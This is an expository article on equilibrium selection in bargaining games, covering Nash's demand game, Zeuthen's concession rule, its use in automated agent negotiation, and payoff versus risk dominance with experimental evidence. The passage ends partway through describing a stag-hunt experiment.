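# Choosing among the equilibria of bargaining games: risk dominance and other theories of selection

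## Why bargaining games have many equilibria

Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that studies which equilibrium rational players will play when a game has more than one. Bargaining is a central case. Two parties who can gain by cooperating usually have many ways to share the gain, and each prefers a larger share. An employer and a union are in this position, as are two states negotiating over trade.

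Economists long held that theory could not predict how such parties would divide the gain. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recall that most attributed the outcome to a vague "bargaining ability", and that even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book launched game theory as a field, left it to psychology. Osborne and Rubinstein (1990), in *Bargaining and markets*, trace the formal theory of bargaining to John Nash's work in the early 1950s. Nash thought that two fully rational people would reach one particular agreement, and he worked out which. But when he modelled the negotiation as a game, it had infinitely many equilibria, and his agreement was only one of them.

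### The bargaining problem

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. Bargaining theory uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, in which the utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. These numbers have no natural unit or zero. As Nash (1950) explains in *The Bargaining Problem*, if u represents someone's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a. So in this theory, it is meaningless to say that one party gained more utility than the other unless we first choose a common unit.

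A bargaining problem is a set of utility pairs that two parties can reach by agreement, together with a disagreement point, the pair they get if they fail to agree. An agreement is Pareto efficient (or just efficient) if no other feasible agreement makes one party better off without making the other worse off. Nash idealised the parties by assuming that they are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows the other's tastes completely.

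In this section's running example, two players can divide one unit of money. Player 1 gets a share x and player 2 gets the rest, 1 − x. Player 1's utility is x and player 2's is 2√(1−x). If they fail to agree, both get zero. The square root makes player 2 averse to risk. A coin toss for the whole unit gives player 2 an expected utility of 1, the same as a quarter of the unit for certain, because 2√0.25 = 1. Player 1 would accept no less than half the unit for certain in place of the same coin toss.

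### The demand game

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. In a strict equilibrium, any player who deviates alone does worse.

In Nash's demand game, both players name a demand simultaneously. If the demands are jointly feasible, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise both get their disagreement utilities, and there is no second round. Binmore and colleagues use the game to model bargaining in which both sides can commit to take-it-or-leave-it positions, though they share Thomas Schelling's doubt that real bargainers can often do so.

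Every efficient division that leaves something for both players is a strict equilibrium of this game. Suppose player 1 demands x and player 2 demands 1 − x, where x is any number strictly between 0 and 1. The demands add up to one, so both players get what they ask for. If player 1 asks for more, the demands add up to more than one and player 1 gets 0. If player 1 asks for less, it gets only that smaller amount. Any other demand therefore leaves player 1 worse off, and the same is true of player 2, since its utility also rises with its share.

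The same argument applies to any bargaining problem, not only the one with the square root. Any efficient utility pair that gives both players more than they would get from disagreement is a strict equilibrium outcome of the demand game. This includes very lopsided divisions, because a player who is sure that the other will demand 0.99 does best to ask for 0.01.

There is also an equilibrium that wastes the whole unit, in which both players demand everything. Each gets nothing, but neither can gain by changing their demand, because the other has left nothing over. This equilibrium is not strict, since a player who switches to another demand loses nothing. Duman and Trockel (2020), in *Nash Smoothing on the Test Bench*, observe that all the other equilibria are efficient. This is true as long as the players do not randomise, because when one player demands less than everything, the other does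 best by demanding all of what remains.

Randomising adds further wasteful equilibria. In the running example, suppose each player can demand either 0.4 or 0.6. If player 2 demands 0.4 two-thirds of the time, player 1 expects 0.4 from either demand (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4) and so is willing to randomise. Player 2 is likewise indifferent if player 1 demands 0.4 about 82% of the time. With these probabilities, both players demand 0.6 and get nothing in about 6% of plays. In more than half of plays, both demand 0.4 and leave a fifth of the unit unclaimed.

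### The unanimity game

In the demand game, players who ask for too little still get what they asked for. In the stricter unanimity game, also called a contract game, each player names a complete agreement, and an agreement takes effect only if both name the same one. Otherwise they get the disagreement point.

Suppose both players name the division that gives player 1 the share x, where x is strictly between 0 and 1. A player who names anything else causes disagreement and gets zero, so this is a strict equilibrium, and again there is one for every x. The wasteful equilibrium also remains. If each player names the division that gives it everything, neither gains by switching to the other's proposal, which gives it nothing.

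The demand game and the unanimity game have the same efficient equilibria, but a player can lose different amounts by making the same mistake in each. Suppose player 2 expects an even split and player 1 asks for 0.45. Player 1 loses 0.05 in the demand game and the full 0.5 in the unanimity game. A theory based on what players risk by deviating may well treat the two games differently.

### Three solutions to the same problem

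Here, a solution is a rule that assigns an agreement to every bargaining problem. The three standard solutions assign different agreements to the running example.

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximizes the Nash product, which is the product of the two parties' utility gains over the disagreement point. Here the product is x · 2√(1−x). Its square, 4x²(1−x), is largest where 8x − 12x² = 0, so x = 2/3. Player 1 gets twice as much as player 2 because player 2 is risk-averse. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, finds an effect in the same direction in a different model, where each player chooses how tough to be and toughness risks a breakdown.

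The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, is the efficient agreement that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Player 1 could gain at most 1 and player 2 at most 2, so the condition is x = √(1−x), or x² + x − 1 = 0, which gives x ≈ 0.618.

The egalitarian solution is the efficient agreement that gives the parties equal utility gains. Setting x = 2√(1−x) gives x² + 4x − 4 = 0, so x ≈ 0.828.

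| Solution | Player 1's share | Player 2's share | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1.155 | 0.770 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.382 | 0.618 | 1.236 | 0.764 |
| Egalitarian | 0.828 | 0.172 | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.686 |

All three divisions are strict equilibria of both games, so checking for equilibrium cannot decide between them.

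### Nash's axioms

Nash defended his solution by listing properties that any reasonable solution should have and proving that only one solution has them all. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, count four:

- Scale invariance: a change in the unit or the zero point of either party's utility does not change the agreement.
- Efficiency: the parties never settle on an agreement when another would give both of them more.
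- Symmetry: if the bargaining problem looks the same after the two parties swap places, they get equal gains.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some agreements become unavailable but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.

The proof uses units of utility in which the agreement with the largest Nash product gives each party a gain of exactly 1, as scale invariance allows. (In the running example, this means multiplying player 1's utility by 1.5 and player 2's by about 0.866.) In these units, no feasible agreement has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some gamble between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, contradicting the fact that (1, 1) has the largest product. All the feasible agreements therefore lie in a larger, symmetric set of gains that add up to at most 2. In that set, (1, 1) must be the solution by symmetry and efficiency. By independence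 of irrelevant alternatives, it is also the solution of the original problem.

Each rival to the Nash solution breaks one of Nash's axioms. The egalitarian solution breaks scale invariance. Writing player 2's utility as √(1−x) instead of 2√(1−x) describes the same preferences, but it lowers player 1's egalitarian share from 0.828 to 0.618. The other two solutions don't change. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a law forbids any division that gives player 2 more than half, the old agreement at 0.618 is still legal, but the most player 2 could gain falls from 2 to about 1.414, and the solution moves to 0.732. The Nash solution stays at 0.667. It is debatable whether this counts for or against Nash, since a party whose best prospects have just shrunk might well expect to settle for less. Van Damme called independence of irrelevant alternatives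 harder to defend than the other axioms.

Even if someone accepts all four axioms, it does not follow that they should demand the Nash share in the demand game. The axioms are conditions on agreements and leave out how the parties reach one. In the demand game, a player's best demand depends entirely on what the other player will demand, so the axioms help only if each player expects the other to act on them. If player 1 is convinced by Nash's axioms but expects player 2 to demand half, player 1 should demand half. If player 1 demands the Nash share of 0.667 while player 2, who finds Kalai and Smorodinsky more persuasive, demands 0.382, the demands add up to 1.049 and both players get nothing.

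Assuming that both players are rational does not determine what each should expect the other to demand. *Strategic Equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) describes one way to work out the consequences of rationality, which is to delete every strategy that is never a best reply to anything the opponent might do, and then repeat the deletion on the strategies that remain. In the demand game this deletes nothing, because any demand d is a best reply to a demand of 1 − d.

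### Refinement and selection

Multiple equilibria are a problem for the usual defence of Nash equilibrium. Nash argued in his doctoral thesis that a rational prediction of play should be unique, and that players who can deduce it should have no reason to depart from it. Only an equilibrium can meet these conditions. But van Damme, in his part of the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published, objects that many games have several equilibria, so the players cannot deduce which one to expect.

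Game theorists have responded to the problem of many equilibria with refinements and selection theories. A refinement adds requirements to Nash equilibrium and discards the equilibria that fail them, usually because they rest on something implausible, such as a threat nobody would carry out. A selection theory must pick exactly one equilibrium.

Refinements can eliminate some equilibria in bargaining. Suppose the players divide a dollar by naming whole numbers of cents, and each occasionally slips and names a number from 0 to 100 at random. In the equilibrium where both demand the whole dollar, player 1 now gains something only when player 2 slips. A demand of 100 succeeds if the slip lands on 0, a chance of 1 in 101. A demand of 50 succeeds if it lands anywhere from 0 to 50, a chance of 51 in 101. Demanding everything is no longer a best reply, so a refinement that requires equilibria to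 withstand such slips eliminates this wasteful outcome.

The same test rules out none of the efficient divisions. Suppose player 1 is to demand 67 cents and player 2 is to demand 33. If player 1 demanded 66 instead, he would still get his money when player 2 demanded 34 by mistake, but he would lose a cent whenever player 2 demanded 33 as expected. If mistakes are rare enough, he does better to demand 67. The same is true at 50–50 and at 1–99. More generally, van Damme points out that strict equilibria like these pass every test of this sort that had been proposed when he wrote.

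Games with several moves can also have many equilibria. When two players take turns making offers, there is a single outcome under suitable conditions. But Binmore and colleagues give an example by Avner Shaked in which three players take turns proposing how to split a cake. If a round's delay reduces the cake's value by no more than half, every possible division is the outcome of some equilibrium that involves no empty threats.

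So a theory that predicts the division needs grounds for choosing among equilibria that are all sound. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten later built a theory meant to pick out one equilibrium in every game, whatever its context. Nash had already seen the need for such a choice in his own demand game. In a passage from *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953), reprinted by Duman and Trockel, he granted that the game will generally have infinitely many equilibria and proposed comparing their stability. That way, he wrote, "we can escape from this troublesome non-uniqueness". He made the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible, then let the uncertainty shrink towards zero.

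## Zeuthen's concession rule and the Nash solution

Nash's demand game does not allow haggling. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had analyzed haggling twenty years before Nash, in a 1930 book on monopoly and economic warfare. He considered employers and unions who start far apart on wages and move closer through concessions, and he asked which side would concede next, given the two current proposals.

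### Risk limits

Suppose each party has made a proposal and can either accept the other's or hold to its own. A party that holds gets its own terms if the other accepts them, but if both hold, the negotiation breaks down. A party's risk limit is the highest probability of breakdown at which it would still hold.

Call player 1's proposal a and player 2's proposal b, and measure utility from the disagreement point, so that breakdown is worth 0. If the probability of breakdown is p, player 1 expects (1 − p) · u₁(a) from holding. Accepting gives it u₁(b) for certain. The two are equal when p is

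r₁ = (u₁(a) − u₁(b)) / u₁(a).

This is player 1's risk limit. Player 2's is r₂ = (u₂(b) − u₂(a)) / u₂(b). In each formula, the numerator is what the player loses by accepting the other's terms instead of its own, and the denominator is what it loses if bargaining breaks down instead of settling on its own terms. Both losses are in the same player's utility, so the unit cancels out. Zeuthen could therefore compare the two limits without assuming a common unit of utility.

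Under Zeuthen's principle, the party with the lower risk limit concedes, and if the limits are equal, both do. A party conceding alone only has to move far enough that the other party now has the lower limit, so it need not accept the other's proposal outright. Harsanyi and Selten's later notion of risk dominance is related to this comparison of risk limits.

In the running example, let player 1 propose x = 0.9 and player 2 propose x = 0.4. Player 1 would get 0.9 from its own proposal and 0.4 from player 2's, so its risk limit is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556. Player 2 would get 1.549 from its own proposal and 0.632 from player 1's, so its limit is about 0.592. Player 1 has the lower limit and must concede, even though player 2 is risk-averse, because player 1 has asked for so much. If player 2 asked for as much by proposing x = 0.1, the limits would be 0.889 for player 1 and 0.667 for player 2,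 and player 2 would have to concede.

### Why the concessions end at the Nash solution

Zeuthen's principle does not mention the Nash product, but Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, showed that it leads to the Nash solution. The proof takes a few lines of algebra. Player 1 concedes when r₁ < r₂, which we can write as

1 − u₁(b)/u₁(a) < 1 − u₂(a)/u₂(b).

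Cancelling the ones and multiplying through by u₁(a) · u₂(b) gives

u₁(a) · u₂(a) < u₁(b) · u₂(b).

The left side is the Nash product of player 1's proposal, and the right side is the Nash product of player 2's. So the player whose proposal has the smaller Nash product always concedes. In the example, the products are 0.569 for player 1's proposal and 0.620 for player 2's.

The conceding party must make a proposal whose product is larger than the other party's to pass the turn. The largest product proposed so far therefore rises with every concession. Once a party proposes the agreement with the largest product of all, the other cannot exceed it and has to accept.

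The table shows the first steps if the players move in hundredths and each concedes as little as it can.

| Player 1 proposes | Player 2 proposes | Risk limits (1, 2) | Nash products (1, 2) | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.556, 0.592 | 0.569, 0.620 | Player 1 |
| 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.540, 0.535 | 0.627, 0.620 | Player 2 |
| 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.529, 0.531 | 0.627, 0.630 | Player 1 |
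| 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.523, 0.513 | 0.644, 0.630 | Player 2 |

The players end at x = 0.67, the closest they can get to the Nash share of two-thirds.

### Why should the lower limit yield?

The algebra is undisputed, but the step from "player 1 has the lower limit" to "player 1 concedes" is doubtful. With a limit of 0.556, player 1 should hold as long as it thinks player 2 is less than 55.6% likely to hold, and it cannot work out that likelihood from the risk limits alone. If both players are sure that player 1 will hold and player 2 will give in, neither has a reason to do otherwise. The same is true if they are sure that player 2 will hold and player 1 will give in. The choice between holding and giving in is therefore itself a game with more than one equilibrium, and Zeuthen's principle is a way of selecting one.

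Harsanyi tried to derive the principle from postulates about rational bargainers. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, lists four:

- Each party maximises its expected utility.
- Each correctly estimates the probability that the other will refuse.
- Both follow the same rule of behaviour.
- A party does not become less likely to refuse when it has more utility to lose by accepting.

By the first two postulates, a party accepts if the probability that the other will refuse is above its own risk limit, and refuses if that probability is below the limit. The consistent patterns are that player 1 accepts and player 2 refuses, the reverse, or both randomise. Since both parties follow the same rule, which one accepts must depend on their risk limits. It must be the party with the lower limit, because otherwise a party would become more willing to accept as its stake grew.

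The randomising pattern is harder to exclude. In it, each party refuses with a probability equal to the other's risk limit, so its own stake does not affect how firm it is. The fourth postulate, as Endriss words it, permits this. Deriving Zeuthen's principle requires the assumption that a larger stake makes a party firmer at some point.

The argument also depends heavily on the postulate that both players follow the same rule. This is natural if rationality prescribes a single way to bargain, but a selection theory has to show whether it does. Harsanyi kept the principle. Dias and Vetschera (2022) report in *Two-party Bargaining Processes Based on Subjective Expectations* that he argued in 1977 that no other rule fits the probabilities that rational players can assign to each other's behaviour.

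The risk limit also ignores the possibility that both parties accept each other's proposals at the same time, but this is a smaller gap in the argument. Endriss (2006), in *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation*, finds that the same party still concedes if a coin toss decides between the two proposals when both accept.

### All or nothing

Saraydar (1965), in *Zeuthen's Theory of Bargaining*, criticized the theory's account of what the parties expect. At every round, each party considers only two outcomes, total capitulation by the other side or breakdown, even though the theory is about partial concessions. By the fourth line of the table, each player has seen the other make small concessions but still calculates as if no more will follow. Saraydar wrote that such bargainers "almost perversely ignore" the earlier offers. He concluded that Zeuthen's solution is really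 the solution of a single round. In his own model of the same kind, the theory only limits the wage to a range.

This criticism seems right if the theory is meant to describe how people haggle. It weakens Harsanyi's equivalence less, because the equivalence holds for any pair of proposals, however the parties arrived at them.

Dias and Vetschera (2019), in *Outside options and confidence in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, also find it odd that each party fears the other will walk out but never considers walking out itself. If breakdown is the worst outcome for both, it is hard to see why a rational party should expect a rational opponent to choose it.

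Their 2022 paper offers a way around this. Negotiations can also collapse for reasons outside the parties' control. For instance, someone else may buy a piece of land while two firms argue over a joint bid for it. Suppose the risk of such a collapse grows as long as neither side moves. In the running example, both players hold at first, while the risk is small. The risk reaches 0.556 before 0.592, so player 1 gives way first.

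On this reading, neither party has to make a threat, and the party with the lower limit yields because its limit is passed first. The reading also relaxes the assumption that each party knows the other's utilities, since each only has to watch the danger and know its own limit. But the parties do need similar estimates of the danger, because a party that overestimates it will concede too early and one that underestimates it may hold out until the deal is lost. *The homeless observer* (Fontaine, 2010) traces how Harsanyi's own attention shifted, between the 1950s and the mid-1960s, to what bargainers do not know about each other.

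### Confidence

Dias and Vetschera also drop the all-or-nothing expectation. In their model, a party that holds its position expects to end up somewhere between the two current proposals. Its confidence, a number between 0 and 1, determines where. At a confidence of 1, it expects to get its own terms, as in Zeuthen's theory, and near 0 it expects little more than the other side is already offering.

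If both utilities are concave, meaning that each extra bit of money adds no more utility than the last, the concessions lead to the agreement that maximises a weighted Nash product, in which each party's utility is raised to the power of that party's confidence. Only the ratio of the two confidences matters, so two timid bargainers reach the same agreement as two bold ones if the ratio is the same. Equally confident bargainers reach the Nash solution. In the running example, player 1's share is 2r/(1 + 2r), where r is player 1's confidence divided by player 2's. Equal confidence gives player 1 two-thirds, as before. If player 1 is twice as confident as player 2, player 1 gets four-fifths, and if player 2 is twice as confident, they split the money equally.

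This preserves the step-by-step process but weakens the theory as a way to select an agreement. Confidence is not part of the bargaining problem, so two pairs of players with the same options and tastes can now reach different agreements, and the model does not determine how confident a rational player should be. Confidence may also change during the negotiation. In later simulations that allowed this, Vetschera and Dias found that the final agreement depends on how fast confidence changes, especially near the end.

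People do not seem to follow the rule closely. In a talk summarised by IIASA (2018), a research institute in Austria, Vetschera compared the rule with experiments on an electronic negotiation system. The negotiators typically conceded less than the rule requires, although following it would have given them better outcomes.

### Getting stuck

Utility is not always concave. A union that has promised its members a certain wage may care far more about the last increase needed to reach it than about earlier increases. The Nash product can then have several peaks, and parties who consider only small changes may stop at one that is not the highest.

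In *Multiple local optima in Zeuthen-Hicks bargaining*, Dias and Vetschera give an example in which a seller asks for a price of 1 and a buyer offers 0.45. The seller comes down to 0.54, the buyer goes up to 0.47, and they settle at 0.50. The largest Nash product is at a lower price, but to get there the buyer would have had to take back an offer. Dias and Vetschera prove that this cannot happen when both utilities are concave, because the Nash product then has a single peak. The same is true of some convex utilities, including power functions such as x². Nash's framework avoids the problem by letting the parties agree on gambles, which leaves the Nash product with a single peak.

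Dias and Vetschera (2022) simulated 200,000 random pairs of utility functions, many of them not concave, with parties who knew both functions and could make large concessions. Equally confident parties always reached the Nash solution. When one party's confidence was 0.95 and the other's was 0.05, they missed the agreement with the largest weighted product in about 37% of cases. The loss was usually modest. When both confidences were above 0.35, the parties achieved on average over 95% of the largest possible weighted product.

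### The rule as a program

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1989), in *Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains*, turned Zeuthen's rule into an algorithm for software agents that divide up work. In each round, both agents make offers at the same time, and neither may take back a concession. They agree when one offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation fails. An agent with the Zeuthen strategy opens with the offer that suits it best, concedes whenever its risk limit is no higher than the other's, and concedes just enough to make it the other's turn to concede.

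The strategy is still used. *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) cites it to justify a method in which agents regroup the parts of a large program by first making the concessions that lose them the least.

Two agents that both use Zeuthen's strategy reach a deal that maximizes the Nash product. But agents may have different designers with different interests, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, want strategies to be stable, meaning that no designer gains by building a more manipulative agent.

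For most of a negotiation, the Zeuthen strategy passes this test. Suppose player 1 uses it and has just moved from 0.9 to 0.87, so it is now player 2's turn to concede. If player 2 stays at 0.4, player 1 also stays where it is, and both get nothing. A designer who knows how player 1 works therefore has no reason to build an opponent that refuses to concede. But if player 2 is already a program that never moves, player 1 gets nothing when it could have had 0.4.

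At the last step, a player can gain by refusing to concede when Zeuthen's rule requires it. In an example from Endriss's *Bilateral Negotiation*, Ann and Bob each have letters for the same two addresses, one at distance 2 from the post office and the other at distance 1. Alone, each would walk 6. If they share the work, whoever takes the near address saves 4 and the other saves 2. Both want the near address, and their risk limits are equal at 0.5. Under Zeuthen's rule both concede and they toss a coin, which saves each of them 3 on average. But if Bob knows that Ann will concede, he can refuse to concede and save 4 for certain. If Ann reasons the same way, neither concedes and both walk the full 6.

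Zlotkin and Rosenschein fix this by having agents randomise at the last step. The strategy becomes an equilibrium, but some of the gain is lost. Ann and Bob would each refuse to concede a third of the time, so the negotiation would fail in one case out of nine and the average saving would fall from 3 to about 2.67. Letting the agents propose lotteries throughout the negotiation works better, because the original strategy is then an equilibrium without modification.

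In a much simpler protocol, each agent proposes one agreement, and the one with the larger Nash product takes effect. Endriss notes that this protocol is stable and efficient but asks why anyone should accept it. Its rules already contain the Nash solution, so it will appeal mainly to designers who accept that solution on other grounds. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, raise a similar doubt about Zeuthen's own scheme, which they think needs outside arbiters to make the players follow it.

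All these versions assume that the agents know each other's tasks, but an agent may gain by lying about its own. If Bob hides his letter for the near address, he appears to gain nothing from a deal that sends him to the far one. The only split with a positive Nash product then sends Ann to the far address and Bob to the near one, where he delivers the hidden letter and saves 4. Lotteries sometimes remove the incentive to lie. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, hiding a letter raises an agent's expected saving from 4 to 6 when the agents can propose only definite divisions of the work, but lowers it to 3.75 when they can propose lotteries.

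## Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Zeuthen's rule chooses between two proposals by comparing how much risk of breakdown each party would accept. Harsanyi and Selten wanted a way to compare any two equilibria of any game. In their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, they used payoff dominance, which compares what the players get in each equilibrium, and risk dominance, which compares how sure the players must be of each other before they play their equilibrium strategies.

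### The stag hunt

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if every player gets more in it.

Risk dominance depends on deviation losses. A player's deviation loss at an equilibrium is what it loses by leaving that equilibrium alone for the strategy it would use in the rival equilibrium. In a game with two players, two strategies each and two strict equilibria, the equilibrium with the larger product of deviation losses risk-dominates the other. (For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance with their tracing procedure, which moves from a prior guess about play to one equilibrium.)

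The stag hunt, which goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's discussion of the social contract, shows how the criteria can disagree. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both go after it, but either can hunt hares alone. Van Damme uses these payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 hunts hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

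The stag hunt has two strict equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. The stag equilibrium payoff-dominates because each player gets 4 instead of 2. But a player who switches from stag to hare while the other keeps hunting stag loses only 1 (4 − 3), while a player who switches from hare to stag while the other keeps hunting hare loses 2 (2 − 0). The product of the two players' losses is 1 for the stag equilibrium and 4 for the hare equilibrium, so the hare equilibrium risk-dominates.

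If player 1 thinks player 2 will hunt stag with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from hunting stag and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from hunting hare. Stag is at least as good only if p is 2/3 or more. Against an opponent who chooses by tossing a coin, the expected payoff is 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare. In symmetric games like this one, the risk-dominant strategy is always the better reply to such an opponent.

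The criteria agree if hunting hare pays less. Suppose it pays x when both players do it and x + 1 when the other player hunts stag. For any x between 0 and 3, both equilibria are strict and the stag equilibrium payoff-dominates. A player who deviates alone loses 3 − x at the stag equilibrium and x at the hare equilibrium, so the stag equilibrium also risk-dominates when x is below 1.5. In global games, where each player observes the payoffs with a small private error, players also switch from stag to hare at x = 1.5.

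### Three equivalent forms

Write s₁ and s₂ for the two players' deviation losses at the stag equilibrium, and h₁ and h₂ for their losses at the hare equilibrium. Player 1 is willing to hunt stag if it thinks player 2 will do so with probability at least

c₁ = h₁ / (s₁ + h₁).

This is player 1's critical belief, and player 2's is c₂ = h₂ / (s₂ + h₂). The stag equilibrium risk-dominates if any one of these conditions holds, and they always hold or fail together:

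- The product of deviation losses is larger at the stag equilibrium: s₁s₂ > h₁h₂.
- The beliefs that the players need for stag have a smaller sum than the beliefs they need for hare, which means that c₁ + c₂ < 1.
- The stag equilibrium has the larger region of supporting beliefs: (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) > c₁c₂.

A square can represent the third condition, with player 1's belief about player 2 along one side and player 2's belief about player 1 along the other. Both players hunt stag in the corner where both beliefs are above the critical level, and both hunt hare in the opposite corner. In van Damme's game, the stag corner covers 1/9 of the square and the hare corner 4/9. In the rest of the square, one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare.

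Expanding the third condition gives 1 − c₁ − c₂ > 0, which is the second condition. Substituting the formulas for c₁ and c₂ into the third condition and clearing the denominators gives the first.

When the players differ, risk dominance depends on the sum of the minimum probabilities at which each is willing to hunt stag. If player 1 will hunt stag when the probability that player 2 does so is at least 0.3, and player 2 requires at least 0.6, the stag equilibrium risk-dominates because the sum is less than 1. This is true even though player 2 would hunt hare if player 1 were equally likely to hunt either.

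All these losses are in utility, so the players' attitudes to risk can change which equilibrium risk-dominates. *Playing It Safe* (Pease and Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which two players get 16 each if both choose A and 8 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets nothing and the other gets 7. If the players care only about average money, A is better against an opponent who chooses by coin toss, by 8 to 7.5. If their utility is the square root of the money, B is better, by 2.74 to 2. The A equilibrium payoff-dominates in both cases, because payoff dominance depends only on which equilibrium each player prefers.

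### Four axioms

Harsanyi and Selten also derived risk dominance in these two-by-two games from four axioms, which van Damme sets out:

- Completeness: either one equilibrium risk-dominates, or the other does, or neither does, and only one of these is true. If joint hare hunting paid 1 instead of 2 in the table above, every deviation loss would be 1 and neither equilibrium would dominate.
- Symmetry: if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria, neither dominates. Suppose two players must name the same division of four coins, either 3–1 or 1–3, and get nothing if they name different ones. The two positions are mirror images, so there is no reason to favour either division.
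- Best-reply invariance: if two games have the same best replies to every belief, they have the same risk-dominant equilibrium. Doubling all of player 1's payoffs in the stag hunt changes nothing.
- Payoff monotonicity: if neither equilibrium dominates, or one already does, making that one more attractive to a player makes it dominant or keeps it so. In the tied stag hunt from the first axiom, raising player 1's payoff from the joint stag hunt from 4 to 5 makes the stag equilibrium dominant.

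Only one rule satisfies all four. Two games have the same best replies exactly when they have the same critical beliefs, so the rule can depend only on c₁ and c₂. In symmetric conflicts like the one over the coins, the critical beliefs add up to 1, so a sum of 1 must be a tie. Raising a player's payoff at an equilibrium lowers the belief that player needs to choose it, so by monotonicity an equilibrium dominates whenever its critical beliefs add up to less than 1.

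Best-reply invariance is the axiom that separates the two criteria. Suppose a tax takes 3 from each player whenever the other one hunts stag. Neither player can affect its own tax, so best replies do not change and the hare equilibrium still risk-dominates. But the joint stag hunt now pays 1 each and joint hare hunting still pays 2, so the hare equilibrium is now payoff-dominant too. Anyone who thinks that rational players should ignore payoffs they cannot influence has a reason to reject payoff dominance. Its defenders must hold that such payoffs matter because they affect which equilibrium the players would want to reach together.

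### Which criterion should come first?

In 1988, Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance. In the stag hunt, each hunter would hunt stag if they could trust the other to do the same, and both would like to have that trust. Harsanyi and Selten assumed that rational players can rely on each other to act on this common interest.

Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the players could not create the trust by talking first. Suppose player 1 plans to hunt hare. It gets 3 if player 2 hunts stag and 2 otherwise, so it wants player 2 to hunt stag. If player 1 plans to hunt stag, it wants this even more. It will therefore promise to hunt stag whatever it plans to do, and player 2 learns nothing from the promise.

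Harsanyi and Selten discussed this argument in a postscript to their book and accepted that free communication might not help. They concluded that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality has to build it into the concept of rationality from the start.

Building payoff dominance into the theory causes a different problem, which van Damme illustrates with three players. Player 3 can end the game at once, which gives everyone 1, or let players 1 and 2 continue. If they both choose A, all three players get 2. If they both choose B, players 1 and 2 get 3 each and player 3 gets nothing. If they choose differently, nobody gets anything. All three players do better when players 1 and 2 choose A than when the game ends at once. But once player 3 has let the game continue, players 1 and 2 do better still by both choosing B. If player 3 expects them to follow payoff dominance,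 it ends the game, and everyone gets 1 instead of 2.

Harsanyi eventually gave up the priority of payoff dominance. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he proposed comparing all the equilibria at once, instead of in pairs, and selecting the least risky. The theory does not use payoff comparisons.

### How people play

Harsanyi and Selten were writing about ideally rational players, so neither criterion has to describe how ordinary people choose. But experiments show how well each criterion predicts people's choices in these games.

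Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, describe a game from an early experiment by Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross (1990). A player who makes the safe choice earns 800 points whatever the other player does. A player who makes the risky choice earns 1,000 if the other does the same and nothing otherwise, so it is worth making only if the player is at least 80% sure that the other will make it too. Most subjects settled on the safe choice. Clark and colleagues ran the game again at the University of Manchester, for ten rounds with a new opponent in each. Their subjects reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium, in which both players make the risky choice, in only 2% of plays.

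Larger groups can do badly even when the payoffs look more inviting. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) had each person in groups of 14 to 16 choose an effort from 1 to 7. Pay depended on the lowest effort in the group, and each step of a player's own effort cost that player 10 cents. Each player earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. Any common effort is a strict equilibrium, and the equilibrium at 7 payoff-dominates the rest.

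Crawford (1991) reports in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* that efforts were widely spread at first, but within ten rounds 72% of subjects had moved to the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, and by the fifth round 96% chose 7, the highest level. When effort became costly again, 84% were at the lowest level within five rounds, despite their recent success at the highest.

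The size of the group helps explain this. If a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1, 7 pays better only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. A player facing one other person therefore needs to be just over 50% sure that person will choose 7, while a player facing 14 others who choose independently needs to be about 95% sure of each one.

Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, tested the criteria more systematically. In their main treatment, 70 students played 16 different stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. In every game, each player earned 90 points if both chose stag and 60 if both chose hare. The payoffs when their choices differed varied across games, so that stag was risk-dominant in half of them.

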